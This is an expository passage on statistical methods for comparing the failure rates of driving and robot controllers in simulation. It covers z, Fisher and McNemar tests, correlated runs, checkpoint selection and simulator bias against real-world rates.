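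Splitting the runs by scenario type can leave too few failures in each category for the normal approximation, even when the overall counts are large enough. *Testing the homogeneity of risk differences with sparse count data* (2018) studied tests of whether the difference between two groups is the same in every subgroup, with one group up to ten times the size of the other. When the data were sparse and the groups unequal, the usual chi-squared procedures failed to control false positives. An engineer would use this kind of test to check whether a controller's improvement is the same in rain, fog and darkness.

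### A z test on crashes per million miles

The approximation also needs the right variance, and that depends on the unit. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, simulated traffic with two models of how drivers depart from their predicted acceleration. One used a bell curve and the other a distribution with a much longer tail. They then tested whether each model's crash rate matched the rate on real roads, using

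$$z=\frac{p_i-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/m_i}}$$

where $p$ is the real rate in crashes per million miles, $p_i$ the simulated rate and $m_i$ the simulated distance in millions of miles.

The term $p(1-p)$ makes sense only if $p$ is a probability. For human drivers, the real rate was about 2 crashes per million miles, which gives a variance of about −2, and that has no real square root. For automated vehicles, the upper end of the reference range was 1.0, which makes the term zero. The printed formula therefore can't have produced the published results.

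A Poisson variance, $p/m_i$, reproduces the value of −8.40 that Chen and colleagues report. The bell-curve model had no crashes in 35.3 million miles of simulated human driving, so with $p$ equal to 2 crashes per million miles, the statistic is $-2/\sqrt{2/35.3}$, or −8.40. Treating every mile as a trial with a crash probability of 0.000002 gives the same answer. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* states the general principle that a probability per trip or scenario calls for a Bernoulli model and a rate per mile or hour calls for a Poisson model.

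The mistake in the formula does not affect the finding about the bell-curve model. The model predicted about 71 crashes and none occurred, and no choice of test could explain that difference.

The results for the long-tailed model are much weaker. Chen and colleagues report 3.1 crashes per million miles for human drivers, with a z of 0.88, and conclude that the rate does not differ significantly from the real one. Under the Poisson variance, these figures imply only about 4 crashes in 1.3 million miles. An exact 95% interval for 4 crashes runs from 0.8 to 7.9 per million miles, so the model's true rate could be less than half the real rate or nearly four times it. For automated vehicles, the reported rate of 1.3 crashes per million miles and z of 0.75 against the upper end of the range imply roughly 8 crashes in 6.3 million miles.

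Chen and colleagues also describe the simulated crash rate of automated vehicles as significantly lower than that of human drivers. Of the two controllers compared, the human drivers have the higher crash rate and less exposure. With the counts inferred above, the z test gives a one-tailed p-value of about 0.07 and the exact conditional test gives about 0.13, so neither result is significant at 5%.

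### Choosing between the tests

When both controllers get the same number of runs and the test is one-tailed at 5%, the normal approximation is not a good reason to reject the z test. An engineer who wants an error rate near 5% over many comparisons can adopt the candidate when it has no failures and the other controller has three. Fisher's test is better for someone who needs the error rate to be at most 5% whatever the total number of failures, or who expects a sceptical regulator to ask how often an equally safe candidate would win when only three failures have occurred.

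When both controllers get the same number of runs, the z test and Fisher's test differ less at stricter significance levels. If the candidate never fails, the z test needs 3 baseline failures for a significant result at the 5% level, and Fisher's test needs 5. At 1% they need 6 and 7, and at 0.1% both need 10.

The normal approximation is especially risky when a strict significance level is combined with unequal numbers of runs. A team that screens 50 candidates and wants at most a 5% chance of any false positive may test each one at the 0.1% level, against a baseline it ran only briefly. The minimum of 14.8 expected failures is not enough for that team, because Martín Andrés and colleagues derived it for levels between 1% and 10%. With 15 expected baseline failures and ten times as many candidate runs as baseline runs, the z test's real error rate at the 5% level is about 5.6%, which most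 people would accept, but at the 0.1% level it is about 0.2%, twice the stated rate.

The exact conditional test avoids the normal approximation and takes one line of arithmetic. With ten candidate runs for every baseline run, the fewest failures that can bring the p-value below 0.001 are three in the baseline and none in the candidate, which give a p-value of $(1/11)^3$, or 1 in 1,331.

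## Whether runs are independent and whether both controllers should face the same scenarios

The p-value of 1 in 1,331 comes from multiplying three chances of 1 in 11, which is correct only if the three failures are independent. If all three happened at the same simulated junction, with small variations in the traffic, they may amount to little more than one failure, and a single failure gives a p-value of 1 in 11, or 0.091. All the simple tests share this weakness because they use binomial or Poisson distributions, which assume independent runs.

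Runs are independent if each has a freshly drawn scenario and its own seed. The scenario fixes the situation, such as the road, the weather and where the other vehicles start. The seed is a number that starts the simulator's random-number generator, which determines whatever the scenario leaves to chance, such as when a pedestrian steps out. Reusing scenarios for one controller makes its results look more certain than they are. Running both controllers through the same scenarios can make the comparison more sensitive, provided the engineer uses a statistical test that accounts for this pairing.

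### Runs that repeat one another

A deterministic simulator gives the same result whenever it runs the same controller with the same scenario and seed. If an engineer splits 37,000 runs across a hundred machines that all start from the same default seed, the machines produce a hundred copies of the same 370 runs. If the baseline fails in one of those 370 and the candidate in none, the totals are 100 failures against 0 and $z$ is 10, although there was only one distinct failure.

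Usually the repetition is only partial. Suppose the engineer runs each scenario with $m$ seeds, and the outcomes of two runs of the same scenario have correlation $\rho$. Each run then shares some of its variation with the $m-1$ others, which multiplies the variance of the failure proportion by the design effect:

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 1,000 scenarios, 20 seeds each and a within-scenario correlation of 0.3, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.3 = 6.7$, so the 20,000 runs give about as much information as 3,000 independent ones.

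When failures are rare, $\rho$ is close to the chance that a controller that has failed once in a scenario will fail there again with a new seed. For example, the baseline might fail 30% of the time in one scenario out of 300 and never in the rest. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and $\rho$ is 0.3. In 20,000 runs it should fail about 20 times, but in only three or four scenarios. If an equally safe candidate gets its own 1,000 scenarios of this kind, the one-tailed z test at the 5% level will wrongly adopt it about a quarter of the time.

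However many seeds the engineer uses, one scenario never gives more information than $1/\rho$ independent runs, so 1,000 scenarios with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to at most 3,333 independent runs. With 20,000 different scenarios and one seed each, every run would count as an independent run. Extra seeds are mainly useful when scenarios are expensive to build.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, describe a driving simulator in which each scenario takes substantial resources to create because it is reconstructed from camera and laser recordings of a real drive. When they repeated episodes without changing anything, 5% of the collision outcomes changed for one driving program and 6% for another. About one episode in five ends in a collision with these programs, so the outcomes of two unrelated episodes would differ about 32% of the time. The correlation between repeats is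 therefore slightly over 0.8, and running an episode a second time adds only about a tenth as much information as an independent run.

The same problem arises in testing robot hands. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of the field, proposes a testing protocol that counts objects instead of trials when the claim is about unfamiliar objects. Trying 20 objects five times each gives 100 trials, but the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, compared with 10 for 100 independent trials. Reducing it to 10 takes about 93 objects. This calculation is somewhat pessimistic because it treats all five trials of an object as one result, as if $\rho$ were 1.

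### Resampling by scenario

The engineer can allow for repetition without knowing $\rho$, by using a bootstrap that draws whole scenarios:

1. Keep all the results from each scenario together, for both controllers and every seed.
2. Draw 1,000 scenarios at random from the 1,000, allowing repeats, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the difference between the two failure rates in this new set.
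4. Repeat several thousand times. The candidate passes at the 5% level if the baseline has the higher failure rate in at least 95% of the sets.

Li and colleagues calculate their intervals by resampling scenes, keeping all seeds of a scene together. In one comparison, they ran the same four driving programs in two kinds of simulated traffic. Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 113 to 139 in 656 matched pairs of episodes, an increase of 4 percentage points with a 95% interval from −2 to 10. Treating all the episodes as independent would give an interval from about 0 to 8. The wider interval implies that the episodes provided only about as much information as half as many independent ones.

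The bootstrap is unreliable when only a few scenarios contain failures. If the baseline fails in 3 of 1,000 scenarios and the candidate in none, about 95% of the resampled sets contain at least one of those three scenarios and so show the candidate failing less often. The candidate therefore just passes at the 95% level. But if the controllers were equally safe, there would be a one in eight chance that all three failures were the baseline's.

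When there are few scenarios, an engineer can use a sign-flip test instead. They subtract the candidate's failures from the baseline's in each scenario, then calculate how often randomly reversing the signs of these differences would give a total at least as favourable to the candidate. With three scenarios, the p-value can't be lower than 1/8, whether each contains one failure or ten. The test is exact if the controllers are equally safe in every scenario, and approximate if they only have the same overall failure rate.

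### McNemar's test

Now suppose the engineer draws many scenarios, uses one seed for each, and runs both controllers through all of them. Each scenario gives a pair of results. Only the discordant pairs, in which exactly one controller fails, provide evidence about which controller is safer.

Scenarios where both controllers fail add equally to both failure rates, so the difference between the rates equals the rate of baseline-only failures minus the rate of candidate-only failures. If the controllers are equally safe, then when only one fails in a scenario, it is equally likely to be either one. McNemar's exact test applies the coin-toss calculation from Fisher's test to these discordant pairs alone.

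Suppose the baseline fails 10 times and the candidate 5 times. Treated as independent runs, these counts give a p-value of 0.15. With paired runs, the p-value depends on how many scenarios defeated both controllers:

| Scenarios where both fail | Only the baseline fails | Only the candidate fails | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.151 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 0.133 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 0.113 |
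| 3 | 7 | 2 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.031 |

In the last row, the candidate fixed five of the baseline's failures and introduced none, so the result is significant at 5%. Applying Fisher's test to paired runs gives a p-value of 0.15 in every row. This doesn't increase the risk of wrongly adopting the candidate, but it loses the benefit of pairing.

The pairs still have to be independent. Running 1,000 scenarios with 20 shared seeds each produces 20,000 pairs, but in discordant pairs from the same scenario, the same controller tends to fail. McNemar's test would then overstate the evidence, so the engineer should resample whole scenarios or use the sign-flip test.

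### How many runs pairing saves

The saving depends on $s$, the share of the candidate's failures that occur in scenarios where the baseline also fails. The planning rule for two proportions becomes

$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,(1+r-2sr)}{p_A\,(1-r)^2}$$

In the running example, this gives 37,100 pairs when $s$ is 0 and 24,700 when it is one-half. When $s$ is 1, the candidate never fails alone, and the failure counts are small enough to calculate the required number of pairs exactly. McNemar's test then needs five baseline-only failures to reach significance at the 5% level. The engineer has an 80% chance of seeing at least five if the expected number is 6.7. These failures occur once in 2,000 pairs, so about 13,400 pairs are enough, compared with about 37,000 runs of each controller without pairing.

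Adding an independent safety monitor to the baseline might come close to this ideal, but retraining the baseline may not. If the two controllers' failures are unrelated, both fail in the same scenario once in 2 million pairs, so 37,000 pairs will probably contain no such case. McNemar's test then gives the same answer as Fisher's. Pairing takes no additional runs, so trying it has almost no downside.

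Running the candidate only in the scenarios where the baseline failed saves time but misses any scenario where only the candidate fails. It can also make an unchanged controller look safer. If the baseline failed in ten scenarios where its failure probability is 30%, running it again in those scenarios with new seeds would produce about three failures, an apparent reduction of 70%.

Pairing also works with sequential testing, because Wald's test for two proportions already uses only the discordant pairs.

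### When a shared seed stops matching

Using the same seed for both controllers produces the same sequence of random numbers, but the simulator may use those numbers for different events in each run. Suppose the whole simulation draws from one sequence, and the candidate brakes a second earlier than the baseline. A pedestrian may then make an extra decision, which uses up a number, so every later event gets a different number than it did in the baseline's run. After that, the two runs may be no more alike than runs with different seeds.

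Giving each source of randomness its own random number sequence prevents much of this. In the simulator Li and colleagues built, every simulated pedestrian and rider has a separate seeded sequence, so a change in the car's driving affects each person only through what they perceive. The match is still imperfect because the simulator adds vehicles when fewer than five are moving within 40 metres of the car, so a faster or slower controller can meet different traffic.

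*CrashDojo* by Jing, Tang and colleagues (2026) describes a simulator that sets in advance which vehicle will create the danger, what it will do (such as cut in from the next lane) and when. The simulator then recalculates that vehicle's path every half second in response to the tested car, so two controllers face the same manoeuvre but not the same path. It also pushes harder for a collision when the tested car keeps its distance, so the more cautious controller may get the harder test.

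McNemar's test remains valid if the conditions in a pair of runs stop matching partway through. But the two controllers' failures then overlap less, so the number of pairs needed rises towards the number of runs per controller that an unpaired test would need.

Forcing the scenarios to match exactly can make the comparison worse. A simulator can make the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. When Li and colleagues did this, 195 of 656 episodes ended in collisions that weren't the tested car's fault, nearly all because a replayed vehicle ran into it from behind. When the other vehicles reacted to the car, only 9 episodes ended in collisions that weren't its fault. Exact replay could therefore make a safe controller look dangerous merely because it brakes earlier than the recorded driver did.

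### What researchers report

Abuelsamen proposes comparing two robot controllers from matched starting positions with McNemar's test. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 70% one, with a two-tailed test at the 5% level and 80% power, would take 57 pairs, compared with 93 trials of each controller without pairing. This assumes that one controller succeeds and the other fails in 30% of pairs. If that happened in 20% of pairs, the lowest possible figure for those success rates, 37 pairs would be enough. If the outcomes were unrelated, it would happen in 50% of pairs, and pairing would not reduce the number of trials. The 30% is a guess, because nobody has run the protocol yet and published studies don't report this figure. A short pilot would give a better estimate.

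Recent driving papers often run every controller through the same scenarios but publish only the totals. Jing and colleagues tested a driving program on 100 shared scenes and counted contact in 55 with traffic from their own generator and in 60 with traffic from an older one. They point out that anywhere from 15 to 55 scenes could have had contact under both generators. The number of discordant pairs, scenes with contact under only one generator, could therefore be anywhere from 5 to 85. McNemar's one-tailed p-value would be 0.03 with 5 discordant pairs and 0.33 with 85.

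The same problem arises when comparing controllers. With the new traffic generator, two of the driving programs had 55 and 60 contacts on the same scenes, so the possible range is the same. Publishing the number of scenes in which both made contact would resolve the problem.

The paper compares the generators with five driving programs on two datasets. In these ten comparisons, the new generator produced more contacts seven times, fewer twice and the same number once. Jing and colleagues warn that these are not independent replications, because the driving programs share scenes.

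Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, added a safety layer to an existing driving program and ran both versions on the same 220 simulated routes. The overall driving score rose by 13.6 points, with a paired 95% interval from 10.1 to 17.2. Collisions fell from 117 to 97 in total, and from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre, but the paper reports no test or interval for either drop.

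If each collision were independent, the totals would give a one-tailed p-value of about 0.09 and the rates per kilometre about 0.003. Neither figure is reliable, because a car can collide several times on one route and the two versions drove the same routes. Resampling the routes would handle both problems, but results may also be correlated between routes of the same type. The 220 routes come from only 44 types of scenario, an average of five routes per type, so a correlation of 0.3 within each type would give a design effect of 2.2. The improvement in driving score would remain clear after that adjustment, but the reduction in collisions might not.

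### Choosing among checkpoints

Teams often save many versions of a controller during training, called checkpoints, and pick the one that fails least. If they then use the same runs to compare it with the baseline, they are likely to overestimate the improvement, because the chosen checkpoint's low failure count was probably due partly to luck.

Suppose a team has 50 checkpoints that all have the same failure rate as the baseline, one in 1,000 runs. Each gets 10,000 separately drawn runs and should fail about ten times, but the best of the 50 will fail only 3.7 times on average. If the team applies Fisher's test to those same runs, about 40% of the time it will wrongly conclude that the best checkpoint is safer than the baseline, compared with 3.2% for a checkpoint chosen in advance. Running all the checkpoints through the same scenarios reduces the bias from picking the best one if they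 tend to fail in the same scenarios, but doesn't remove it.

The remedy is to choose the checkpoint with one batch of runs and test it with another. The winner's luck doesn't carry over, so its expected number of failures in 10,000 new runs goes back to ten and the test's error rate to 3.2%. For this reason, Uesato and colleagues ran new episodes to check their choice among 50 humanoid agents. The new batch needs new scenarios as well as new seeds, because a checkpoint may have won by handling the old scenarios unusually well. Li and colleagues follow this rule for the network that cleans up their simulated camera images. Of their 58 driving scenes, they used two to train the network and one to select it, and excluded all three from the driving tests.

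A team that can't do new runs can instead test all 50 checkpoints at the stricter 0.1% level. Studies that report many results need a similar adjustment. Abuelsamen gives the example of twelve methods evaluated in seven ways, which produces 84 confidence intervals. At the 95% level, about four will miss the true value by chance.

Reusing one set of baseline runs for a series of candidates creates a related problem. Suppose the baseline was unlucky and failed 16 times in 10,000 runs instead of the expected ten. Each equally safe candidate compared with those runs, using 10,000 runs of its own, then has a 22% chance of passing Fisher's test. These errors are correlated because every comparison uses the same unlucky baseline. Running the baseline again for each final test prevents one unlucky set of runs from raising the error rate for the whole series.

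## What a difference in simulation says about deployment

Even a fresh test with independent scenarios shows only which controller fails less often in the simulator. The engineer can conclude the same about real use only if each kind of scenario is about as common in the simulation as in use, and the simulator does not understate one controller's failures much more than the other's.

### Matching the scenarios to real use

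*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* defines the rate that matters as the probability of failure per scenario, for a scenario drawn at random from the operational profile. A list of the conditions a car should be able to handle is not a profile, because it gives no frequencies. If scenarios of type $i$ make up a share $w_i$ of real use, and the controller fails in them with probability $\theta_i$, its overall rate is

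$$\theta=\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i$$

Suppose half the simulated runs take place at night, but only 20% of real driving does:

| Failures per 10,000 runs | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| At night | 20 | 4 |
| By day | 0 | 6 |
| Overall in simulation (half at night) | 10 | 5 |
| Overall in use (20% at night) | 4 | 5.6 |

The candidate fails half as often as the other controller in simulation but 40% more often in deployment, even though the simulator predicts the outcome of every individual run correctly. The candidate is safer only where more than about 27% of driving happens at night.

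The engineer can make the correction by weighting each scenario type's failure rate by its share in deployment, as in importance sampling. This calculation is easier than finding the shares, which change over time with new roads and roadworks. Reporting failure rates by scenario type lets anyone with a different mix of scenarios recalculate the overall rate. If the candidate fails less often in every type, its overall rate is lower whatever the shares are, provided the mix within each type matches deployment.

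### When the simulator leaves out a failure

Now suppose the profile is right and, as in the running example, the baseline fails 10 times per 10,000 simulated runs and the candidate 5. The candidate uses a new sensor that sometimes fails in a way the simulator doesn't model, which adds 8 failures per 10,000 real runs. The candidate's real rate is therefore 13 per 10,000, while the baseline's is still 10, so the engineer would be installing the controller that fails more often.

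More simulation makes the test more likely to favour the candidate, even though the candidate fails more often in use. A million runs of each controller would put the upper bound on the rate ratio at about 0.55, while the true ratio in use is 1.3, because the bound covers only chance variation between simulated runs.

Other errors in the simulator do less harm:

| Error in the simulator | Baseline's real rate per 10,000 | Candidate's real rate per 10,000 | Real rate ratio |
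|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Reports half of each controller's failures | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Omits a fault that adds 8 to both | 18 | 13 | 0.72 |
| Omits a fault that adds 8 to the candidate | 10 | 13 | 1.3 |

A simulator that scales both rates equally preserves the order and the ratio, even if both rates are badly wrong. A fault that adds equally to both preserves the order but shrinks the relative improvement. In general, let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the simulated rates, and let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the amounts by which the real rates exceed them. The candidate is really safer only if

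$$g_B-g_A<s_A-s_B$$

In the example, the left side is 8 per 10,000 and the right side is 5. The right side shrinks as controllers improve. If a later comparison has simulated rates of 5 and 2.5 per 10,000, an omitted fault that adds 3 per 10,000 to the new controller's failure rate would reverse the order.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* points out that simulated failures which never happen on the road may be tolerable, while hazards missing from the simulation are catastrophic. This is right when judging one controller, but when comparing two, false failures are also dangerous if they affect the baseline, because they make the candidate look better than it is.

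An unequal gap is most likely when the candidate has new hardware, or when its designers improved it by fixing the failures they saw in the simulator. Those fixes lower the simulated failure rate but may not prevent any of the failures that the simulator leaves out.

### Checking simulated rates against real ones

The same paper proposes a check called Risk Estimation Fidelity. The engineer estimates one controller's failure rate from real scenarios ($\hat\theta_r$) and from simulated ones ($\hat\theta_s$), chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and accepts the simulator if

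$$P\bigl(|\hat\theta_s-\hat\theta_r|\le\varepsilon\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

The difference between the estimates comes from chance variation in both the simulated and real samples and from the simulator's bias. More data reduces the chance variation but not the bias, which only a better simulator can reduce.

In the paper's example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The simulator passes if there is at least a 95% probability that the two underlying rates are within 2 percentage points of each other. The observed difference is 1.15 points, with a standard error of 0.88. A bell curve with that centre and spread puts the probability at 83%, so the simulator fails the test.

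The next step is to run more simulations. With 102 near misses in 4,000 runs, the probability rises to 91%, but mostly because the simulated near-miss rate happened to rise to 2.55%. At the original 2.25%, even unlimited simulation would give a probability of only 85%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios. The simulator barely passes after an improvement raises its near-miss rate to 2.9%.

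The paper then runs the accepted simulator 50,000 times and gets a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval of 2.7% to 3.0%. The accepted conference version of *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* widens that interval by the tolerance, giving a 90% interval of 0.7% to 5.0% for the real rate. The 500 road scenarios alone give a narrower 90% interval, about 2.1% to 4.7%, so the simulations add nothing. A revised version drops the widened interval and requires separate evidence that the simulator matches real operation, such as the quality of its physical models.

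The paper warns that the calculation is unreliable when failures are rare. A small real sample will usually contain none, so a simulator that produces too few failures could pass. In the sensor example, the candidate fails in 13 of every 10,000 real runs but only 5 of every 10,000 simulated ones. A sample of 500 real runs would show no failures 52% of the time. Detecting that the real rate is higher than the simulated one would take about 8,000 real runs, for a one-tailed test at the 5% level with 80% power.

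Comparing two controllers also requires a much smaller tolerance. If each controller's real failure rate may differ from its simulated rate by up to $\varepsilon$, the real difference between the controllers may differ from the simulated difference by up to $2\varepsilon$. A simulated difference of 5 per 10,000 is therefore sure to have the same sign in reality only if the tolerance is below 2.5 per 10,000. The paper's tolerance is 200 per 10,000. Even if the observed real and simulated rates agreed exactly, passing the test at a tolerance of 2.5 per 10,000 would take about 61,000 real runs of the baseline and 31,000 of the candidate. That total of about 92,000 exceeds the 74,200 real runs needed to compare the controllers directly, without a simulator.

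Matching failure rates in simulation and on the road don't show that the failures are the same. A simulator could produce 10 failures per 10,000, all at junctions, while the real car has 10 per 10,000, all in fog. A candidate controller that eliminated the junction failures would then have no failures in simulation but be no safer on the road.

### Adding a few real trials

Several recent methods use real trials to correct simulated results instead of just passing or failing the simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use prediction-powered inference, a way of combining many cheap predictions with a few real measurements. Their method, SureSim, runs a robot controller in $n$ real set-ups and in simulated copies of them, then adds $N$ further simulations. With real scores $Y_i$ and simulated scores $f_i$,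 the simplest form of the estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)+\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j$$

The first average measures the simulator's bias and removes it from the second. The estimate is therefore right on average no matter how biased the simulator is, but it is precise only if the simulator's errors are consistent.

In the test, a robot arm picked up toy kitchen objects and was scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit. With 60 paired objects and 700 more simulated ones, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For a second controller, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. When that controller started only from easier positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

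Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give a formula for the gain from a closely related method. With $n$ paired runs, $k$ extra simulated runs and a correlation $\rho$, the variance of the estimate is this fraction of what the real runs alone would give:

$$1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2$$

On recorded drives through intersections, simulated and real values of the distance to the nearest vehicle were almost perfectly correlated. The method cut the variance by 82.9%, so 138 real drives gave an estimate as precise as about 800 would have without it. For a four-legged robot's speed errors, where the correlation was 0.07, the gain was negligible. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) does not need paired simulated and real runs. It trains a neural network on data from simulations, older software versions or other cities to predict the real result, which cut the variance by up to 38.4%.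 The runs used to correct the network's errors must still come from deployment conditions.

None of these experiments measures a rare failure, and the formula shows why rare failures are hard to measure. If the real and simulated failure rates are equal and small, $\rho$ is roughly the share of real failures that also occur in the simulated copy of the same scenario. To halve the number of real runs, the simulator would have to reproduce about 70% of individual failures. In the sensor example, it can reproduce at most 5 of every 13 candidate failures, which limits the variance reduction to 38%. Even an 82.9% reduction in variance would leave about 6,300 real runs of each controller in the running example. Luo and colleagues state in *Sim2Val* that measuring rare, extreme outcomes is critical but outside the paper's focus.

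Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, identify the common limit. Simulated data are easy to produce but real data stay scarce, so more simulation doesn't bring a proportional gain in knowledge about real performance. They use simulators to decide how much weight each real trial should get. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, develop the idea into a confidence interval that works like an e-value. Before each real trial, the program uses a bank of simulators to place a bet against every possible value of the robot's average score. It rules out the values whose bets win. Only real outcomes decide the bets, so a bad simulator widens the interval but can't invalidate it. The intervals were on average about 52% narrower than those of competing methods.

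This approach needs at least as many real runs as the rule of three, however good the simulators are. If every real run succeeds, the largest allowed bet against a failure rate of $p$ multiplies the evidence by only $1/(1-p)$ per run, so reaching the threshold of 20 takes about $3/p$ real runs.

All these methods estimate the average performance of one controller. In March 2026, Snyder and colleagues wrote that existing rigorous methods for combining hardware and simulation "do not address policy comparison". An engineer could apply the SureSim formula to the difference between two controllers if both run in the same real set-ups, but failures would still be rare.

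*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) ranks several controllers using only real trials, but uses a simulated ranking to divide the allowed error rate among the pairs. Pairs that look easy to separate get a larger share, and once the test has decided a pair, its share passes to the others. If the simulated ranking is wrong, more real trials are needed, but the error rate doesn't rise. The method needed up to 50% fewer real trials than other rigorous methods. With two controllers, though, there is only one pair, and it gets the whole allowed error rate whatever the simulated ranking is.

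*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) covers a controller that its designers keep updating. Each update must pass a test before deployment, and the error probabilities allowed for successive tests add up to a fixed total (for example, 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on add up to 5%). With high probability, every deployed version then stays within a fixed safety limit, however inaccurate the simulator is. This doesn't show that a new version is safer than the last, since both could be within the limit even if the new one is less safe.

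### How far to trust a simulated ranking

Simulated rankings have usually been right when researchers checked them on real robots. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) ran five controllers on the same 45 object layouts in simulation and on a real arm. Every controller did better in simulation, but the order was identical, a match that a random ordering would produce once in 120 times. *DREAM* (2026) found the opposite bias, with simulated success mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low, but simulation still ranked three controllers correctly on both tasks. In both studies, the simulation error was roughly the same across controllers, so it didn't change their ranking.

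*YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two controllers in nine combinations of scene and task. The one that did better in simulation also did better in reality in eight of them. In the ninth, one controller's success rate was 40% in reality and 37.5% in simulation, while the other's was 35% in reality and 73.75% in simulation. The simulated rate was therefore nearly right for the first controller and about 39 points too high for the second, an unequal gap like the one in the sensor example.

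Simulation can also make a difference look more certain than it is. *SO-101 Bench* compared an AI agent that directs other controllers with the best of those controllers. In simulation, only the agent succeeded in 10 layouts and only the controller succeeded in 2, for a two-tailed McNemar p-value of 0.04. On the real arm, the counts were 10 and 5, and the p-value was 0.30.

The failures in these studies are missed grasps and dropped objects, which happen in a large share of attempts and which simulators are built to reproduce. The studies provide little evidence about events that occur 5 times in 10,000 runs. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that ordinary simulation alone does not capture rare physical events, the behaviour of motors and brakes, or people's reactions. It calls for both simulated and real testing, with a statistical or formal link between claims about the two.

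Regulators have taken a similar position. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers may use validated virtual tests as part of a wider safety case, and must keep monitoring their vehicles in service. Virtual testing tools must also meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). In November, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported a shared method for developers to show that their virtual results are trustworthy.

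The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. A simulated ranking is good evidence for choosing which of ten candidates to test in real trials, where a mistake only wastes some testing time. To claim that the candidate is safer in use, testers also need a reason to believe that whatever the simulator omits affects both controllers about equally. This is easier to argue when the controllers differ by a small change to the planning software than when one has a new sensor. Supervised real trials can then reveal faults that the simulator missed, but they have to be long, because testers need about 3,700 real runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure from a fault that causes 8 failures per 10,000 runs.
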